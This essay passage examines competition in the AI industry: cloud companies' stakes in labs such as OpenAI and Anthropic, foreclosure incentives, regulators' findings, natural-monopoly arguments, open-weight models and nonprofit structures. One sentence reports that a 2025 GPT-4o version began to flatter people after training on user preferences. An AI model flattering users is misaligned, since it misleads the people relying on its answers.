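The CMA mainly worried that Microsoft might stop its rivals from getting OpenAI's models. Microsoft would need power over OpenAI to do this, and the April 2026 terms have removed most of the danger. A cloud company can also foreclose competition without such power, by turning away its own customers.

In an invented example, a cloud company owns part of Lab A, and a rival, Lab B, asks to rent computing power from it. Refusing costs the cloud company $2 billion in lost profit but also weakens B, which adds $10 billion to A's value. If the cloud company owns 27 percent of A, it gains $2.7 billion from that increase, so refusing leaves it $700 million better off. If it owns 10 percent, it gains only $1 billion, and refusing leaves it $1 billion worse off. Refusing is profitable only when the stake is above 20 percent, so a cloud company with no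 stake in A would rent to B.

Refusing B can become unprofitable if B has an alternative. If B finds another cloud at a slightly higher price, so that A gains only $3 billion, a 27 percent stake brings in $810 million, much less than the $2 billion lost. A shortage of computing makes refusal more profitable, because the cloud company can rent the same machines to someone else. If refusing B costs only $500 million and A still gains $10 billion, even the 10 percent stake makes refusal profitable. A share of A's revenue strengthens the incentive to refuse, but a cap like the one in Microsoft's new agreement limits this, since extra sales add nothing to Microsoft's revenue share once OpenAI has paid the full amount.

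AI chips were in short supply when these partnerships grew. The FTC staff report describes waits of several months for them on the major clouds in 2023. One cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, and according to another document, a few large customers on steep discounts were hoarding chips. None of this proves that anyone refused a rival to help a partner. The staff said only that a cloud company "might consider" doing so.

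The report has better evidence of a different harm, the loss of a potential competitor. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. If that kept the company from developing its own models, the investment reduced competition without an acquisition. Elsewhere in the documents, a cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" to becoming a significant model developer itself, so a partnership can also help create a competitor.

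The FTC staff drew no conclusions about legality. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who soon became the agency's chairman, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), arguing that such a quick, narrow study could support only limited conclusions. The report's significance under President Trump was still uncertain in August 2025, according to the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). The CMA's obstacle would not arise under American law, however, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers partial stakes whether or not they bring control.

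### Anthropic's two backers, and Nvidia

By January 2025, two competing cloud companies had backed Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google had committed about $2.55 billion, according to public reports collected by the FTC, and both reportedly held non-voting shares. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. Having two suppliers made it safer from foreclosure than OpenAI had been, since neither could cut it off without sending the business to the other. But Amazon and Google each design chips that are available only on their own clouds, so moving work between them can mean rewriting software. If Amazon makes its planned investment in OpenAI, it will have stakes in both labs, which would give it less reason to cut off either one but also less reason to want them to compete hard. A third lab in which Amazon owned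 nothing would still be at risk of foreclosure.

Nvidia, which joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round, supplies chips to both cloud companies and labs, so in a shortage it could favour a lab it partly owned by delivering to it first. Its software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, which makes customers slow to switch. Yet Nvidia isn't one of the five companies Wu usually has in mind, and a quarantine covering only those five would leave it free to invest in labs. Wu doesn't address this in his known remarks.

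### The case for the deals

The main defence of these partnerships is that the challengers would be much weaker without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that this would rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for the labs it studied, and that some of the discounts these companies gave were much bigger than those advertised publicly. The CMA accepted that such partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and help them bring models to market faster.

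This is a serious problem for Wu's argument. If a quarantine had barred Microsoft from investing in 2019, OpenAI might never have been able to build ChatGPT, the product that made it a threat to Google. Someone else might have invested the first $1 billion, but nobody can know. The objection gets weaker as a lab grows. By late 2024, OpenAI could raise billions from investors outside Big Tech, so it no longer had to accept Microsoft's terms to get funding.

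The defence also explains why a lab would accept money and computing from a cloud company, but not why the cloud company needed exclusivity. In at least one partnership, the lab couldn't release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. According to the FTC's summary of the study, the cloud companies also learned about their partners' finances and future plans, and one called this information a "multi-year crystal ball" into the need for AI infrastructure. The FTC staff couldn't tell whether the labs could have got the computing without such terms.

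The investors also took less risk than the headline sums suggest, because the labs spent money on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC staff called "circular spending." One cloud company thought that if its partner failed, it could rent the hardware to others or use it itself.

A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. It would let cloud companies sell computing to labs and hold small stakes in them, but bar them from demanding exclusivity and require them to offer rival labs comparable terms. Wu hasn't proposed this for AI. The rule would be closer to net neutrality than to the AT&T settlement, and it wouldn't require Google to give up DeepMind. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on ownership, because a regulator would have to judge whether a lab that waited six months for chips had been discriminated against or was affected by an ordinary shortage.

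## Whether rival labs, open models or nonprofit structures can prevent an AI monopoly

The rules Wu favours all have drawbacks, which are justified only if AI would otherwise end up with too little competition. The Trump White House has said it sees no such danger. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, told an antitrust event in March 2026 that enforcers should be wary of intervening. He said the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that every week one of them leapfrogged another on some benchmark (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

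### Rivalry between the labs

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argues in a *New York Times* essay (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability*, 2026) that people can change chatbots so easily that developers have to pass their gains on to users. OpenAI's subscription has stayed at $20 a month since it was introduced three years earlier, while the product has improved greatly. An analysis Furman cites puts the price of GPT-4-level performance at $20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) in late 2022 and $0.40 now, a fall of about 70 percent a year. Employees also move between the labs, whereas Silicon Valley companies once agreed not to poach one another's staff.

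Falling prices fit both Wu's theory and Furman's, because Wu expects platforms to raise prices only after it becomes hard for customers to leave. The two theories differ on whether customers will still be able to leave in ten years.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the AI industry's structure will keep it competitive. They are responding to law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly and want the government to act now. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two firms could. Railways came close to this because laying track was expensive and running one more train cost little. AI looks similar because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap.

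Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs should be judged relative to the size of the market. They suppose that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and that answering users' questions costs OpenAI perhaps $5 billion, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. A market that large can pay for several such models. They acknowledge in a footnote that the frontier labs lose a lot of money, and attribute this mainly to research and growth. But a lab that stopped doing research would soon fall behind, so much of that spending is also a fixed cost of staying in the market, and their calculation leaves it out.

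Narechania and Sitaraman also expect a network effect, in which more users give a lab more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer matters much. Labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress therefore depends on good problems and simulated environments, which engineers build. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. They concede that user data might matter again once models learn physical trades such as electrical work.

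They don't think the small number of frontier companies is a problem either. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model. In 2017 Google had the key invention, the money and the data centres, but two start-ups overtook it. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a narrower contest, with OpenAI and Anthropic setting the pace for everyone else.

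Goldstein and Salib argue that the government should do nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when companies face some competition but can still profit from what they invent.

Little of this contradicts Wu. He too rejects the "natural monopoly" label. According to Kim (2026), in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, he considers such claims about technology platforms premature and possibly dangerous. Wu is concerned with what Big Tech does to its challengers, which Goldstein and Salib address less fully. They set vertical integration aside and concede that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. They play down Big Tech's investments in the labs because no investor owns a lab outright, but Microsoft's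 contracts gave it power over OpenAI that its shares did not. They examine price regulation, public funding, a government lab and sharing profits with users, but not merger control. If competition in AI depends on having several independent labs, that is a good reason to stop Google or Amazon from buying one.

### Emotional attachment

Wu doubts that rivalry will last because customers may be reluctant to switch. In the Columbia Magazine interview *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, he describes companies that offer nearly everything a customer wants, so that small nuisances such as retyping a card number are enough to keep people from leaving. He calls emotional attachment "a powerful tool" for the same purpose. He says that designing an AI to become someone's friend or lover so that it can extract money or data is manipulative, and that the law may eventually have to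 forbid it. He fears a lasting monopoly that stops improving.

This mechanism differs from a network effect because it works on each person individually and doesn't depend on training data or on how many other people use the product. Goldstein and Salib's reply about user data therefore doesn't answer it. They mention that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's and take such differences as a reason to expect several products to survive, but the same preference could grow into the attachment that worries Wu.

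Attachment needn't produce a single monopoly, however, because it makes Claude users as hard for rivals to win over as Gemini users. If everyone became attached to the chatbot they use today, the market would split into several loyal groups, and each developer could overcharge its own. One company could dominate only if it had most of the users when the attachments formed. OpenAI is the most likely candidate, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

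According to Apptopia figures reported by Aventine, ChatGPT had 69 percent of daily US users at the start of 2025 but only 45 percent a year later, while Gemini went from 15 to 25 percent. This may reflect easy switching, but a share can also fall without anyone leaving if the market grows. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), by academics at several North American universities, finds that major launches have tended to expand the market. Suppose ChatGPT had 69 million of 100 million users and the market then doubled. A 45 percent share would be 90 million people, so ChatGPT would have gained 21 million users even though its share fell by 24 points.

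These figures also don't separate people who confide in a chatbot, the group Wu's argument is about, from people who use it to tidy spreadsheets. Companies choosing a model for their programmers have less reason to feel attached to one, and Axios says that by spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. But companies have other difficulties in switching, since a wrong choice can mean spending millions of dollars on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter.

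The figures give Wu a different reason for concern, because Google is one of the incumbents he hoped AI would challenge. *Three Bets on AI's Future* estimates that in December 2025 Gemini had about 12.5 percent of the mobile market and Claude less than 0.5 percent, although Claude earned over 40 times as much per user. A small lab can evidently support itself with customers who pay well. But Google doesn't need its chatbot to be profitable, and Ethan Mollick, who teaches and writes about AI, told Aventine that the company "can absorb much higher losses if it needs to."

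That advantage would matter most if investors lost enthusiasm. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Furman's evidence comes from a boom, when even weak competitors could raise money.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models might restrain the leading labs even if few rivals remained at the frontier. Wu has made no known comment on them, so his view can only be inferred from what he has said about other open systems. EFF asked him about Mastodon, a social network with an open protocol and no single owner. He saw "some promise" in it but called such efforts long overdue, because they have to compete with companies that already have every advantage of size.

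He is also cautious about interoperability rules, which make a company connect its system to its rivals' systems. He told EFF that they worked fairly well for telephones in the early twentieth century, and gave keeping your number when you change carriers as a modern example. But he thinks sabotage undermined the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tried to open local telephone networks to competitors. He joked to Chicago Booth Review that economists are drawn to interoperability "like moths toward a light". He thinks it works only where a system has a natural place to divide it. Luigi Zingales, one of the hosts, had seen on the board of an Italian telecoms company how a network's owner holds back its competitors, and concluded that somebody else should own the network. Wu called himself "a huge believer" in this kind of structural separation.

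By these standards, an open-weight model looks better than forced interoperability, because a developer can't degrade or take back weights it has already published. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic could not have done that to a company running a downloaded model on its own machines. But publication is voluntary, so the next model may not be open.

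By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. In August, *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) singled out GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind Kimi, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model led the open models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap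 AI with open weights* (2026).

Open models can hold down the price of a stronger model for routine work, but much less so where errors are expensive. Take those two success rates, 85% for the leading model and 65% for the open one, and suppose that a job costs $10 with the leading model and $1 with the open one. If each failure costs the customer $20 to repair, the average cost per job, including repairs, is $13 with the leading model and $8 with the open one, so the customer chooses the open one. If each failure costs $200, the averages are $40 and $71, and the lab could raise its price from $10 to almost $41 before the customer would save money by switching.

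Goldstein and Salib expect open models to stay close behind the frontier. Performance improves slowly as developers add computing power, so a model that is nearly as good costs far less to train. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which easily outperformed GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4. Critics object that the V3 figure excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research costs too. They also say V3 arrived just a year after GPT-4, but the gap was about 21 months.

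They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Another Epoch analysis in their footnotes, from 2024, found that the computing cost of the largest models was doubling every eight months. If both trends hold and the leader spends $1 billion on a model today, a follower can spend $250 million to match the leader's model from eight months ago, which cost $500 million. Eight months later, the leader spends $2 billion and the follower $500 million. The follower always spends a quarter as much as the leader, but its own spending doubles every eight months, and it gives the finished model away.

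Few organisations can keep releasing large open-weight models. Amazon has a commercial reason to try, because anyone who downloads one still needs machines to run it on, and Amazon rents them out. A free model takes revenue from the labs but can bring the cloud companies more customers, so open weights are a much weaker check on Amazon, Microsoft and Google than on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Nonprofit structure

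OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Wu approves of that kind of safeguard. He told EFF that Wikipedia was really the only major internet organisation founded early this century that "got it right", by insulating itself from certain temptations. He also praised Mozilla, and he thinks the *New York Times* has a better ownership structure than Google.

OpenAI's safeguards disappointed Wu. Adapting the joke about the Holy Roman Empire, he said that the company was "no longer open, nor non-profit", and that its circuit breakers "have just been blown straight through." He thought the business press had taken a narrow view of the board that dismissed Altman, and he was scathing about the board that replaced it. The joke was legally wrong, since a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, but it was a fair judgement about who had won the boardroom fight.

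Wu later told Chicago Booth Review that "structure beats good intentions", using Google as his example. Zingales offered OpenAI as a counterexample. He said it had the right structure but had just obtained permission to become a for-profit company, after what he understood to be heavy lobbying of the attorney general. He took this as proof that "when there is enough money on the table, structure doesn't matter." Wu conceded that "maybe you need good intentions and structure." Bethany McLean, the other host, added that somebody has to hold an organisation to its original structure.

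Zingales overstated the change, because OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit foundation in formal control of the new company. But formal control had proved weak in 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, as the structure allowed, and then reinstated him under pressure from staff and Microsoft. A charter can determine who appoints the chief executive, but it can't stop engineers from leaving or provide computing power. Wikipedia has never had to raise billions of dollars from investors, which may explain its survival better than its design does.

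Even if a lab's nonprofit structure held, it would do more to limit extraction than to prevent monopoly. Wikipedia has no serious rival as a general encyclopaedia in English, and Wu doesn't object, because it doesn't use that position to take people's money or data. A dominant nonprofit lab might charge fair prices, but Wu's political worry would remain, because a government that wanted to influence what people learn from AI would still need to threaten only one organisation.
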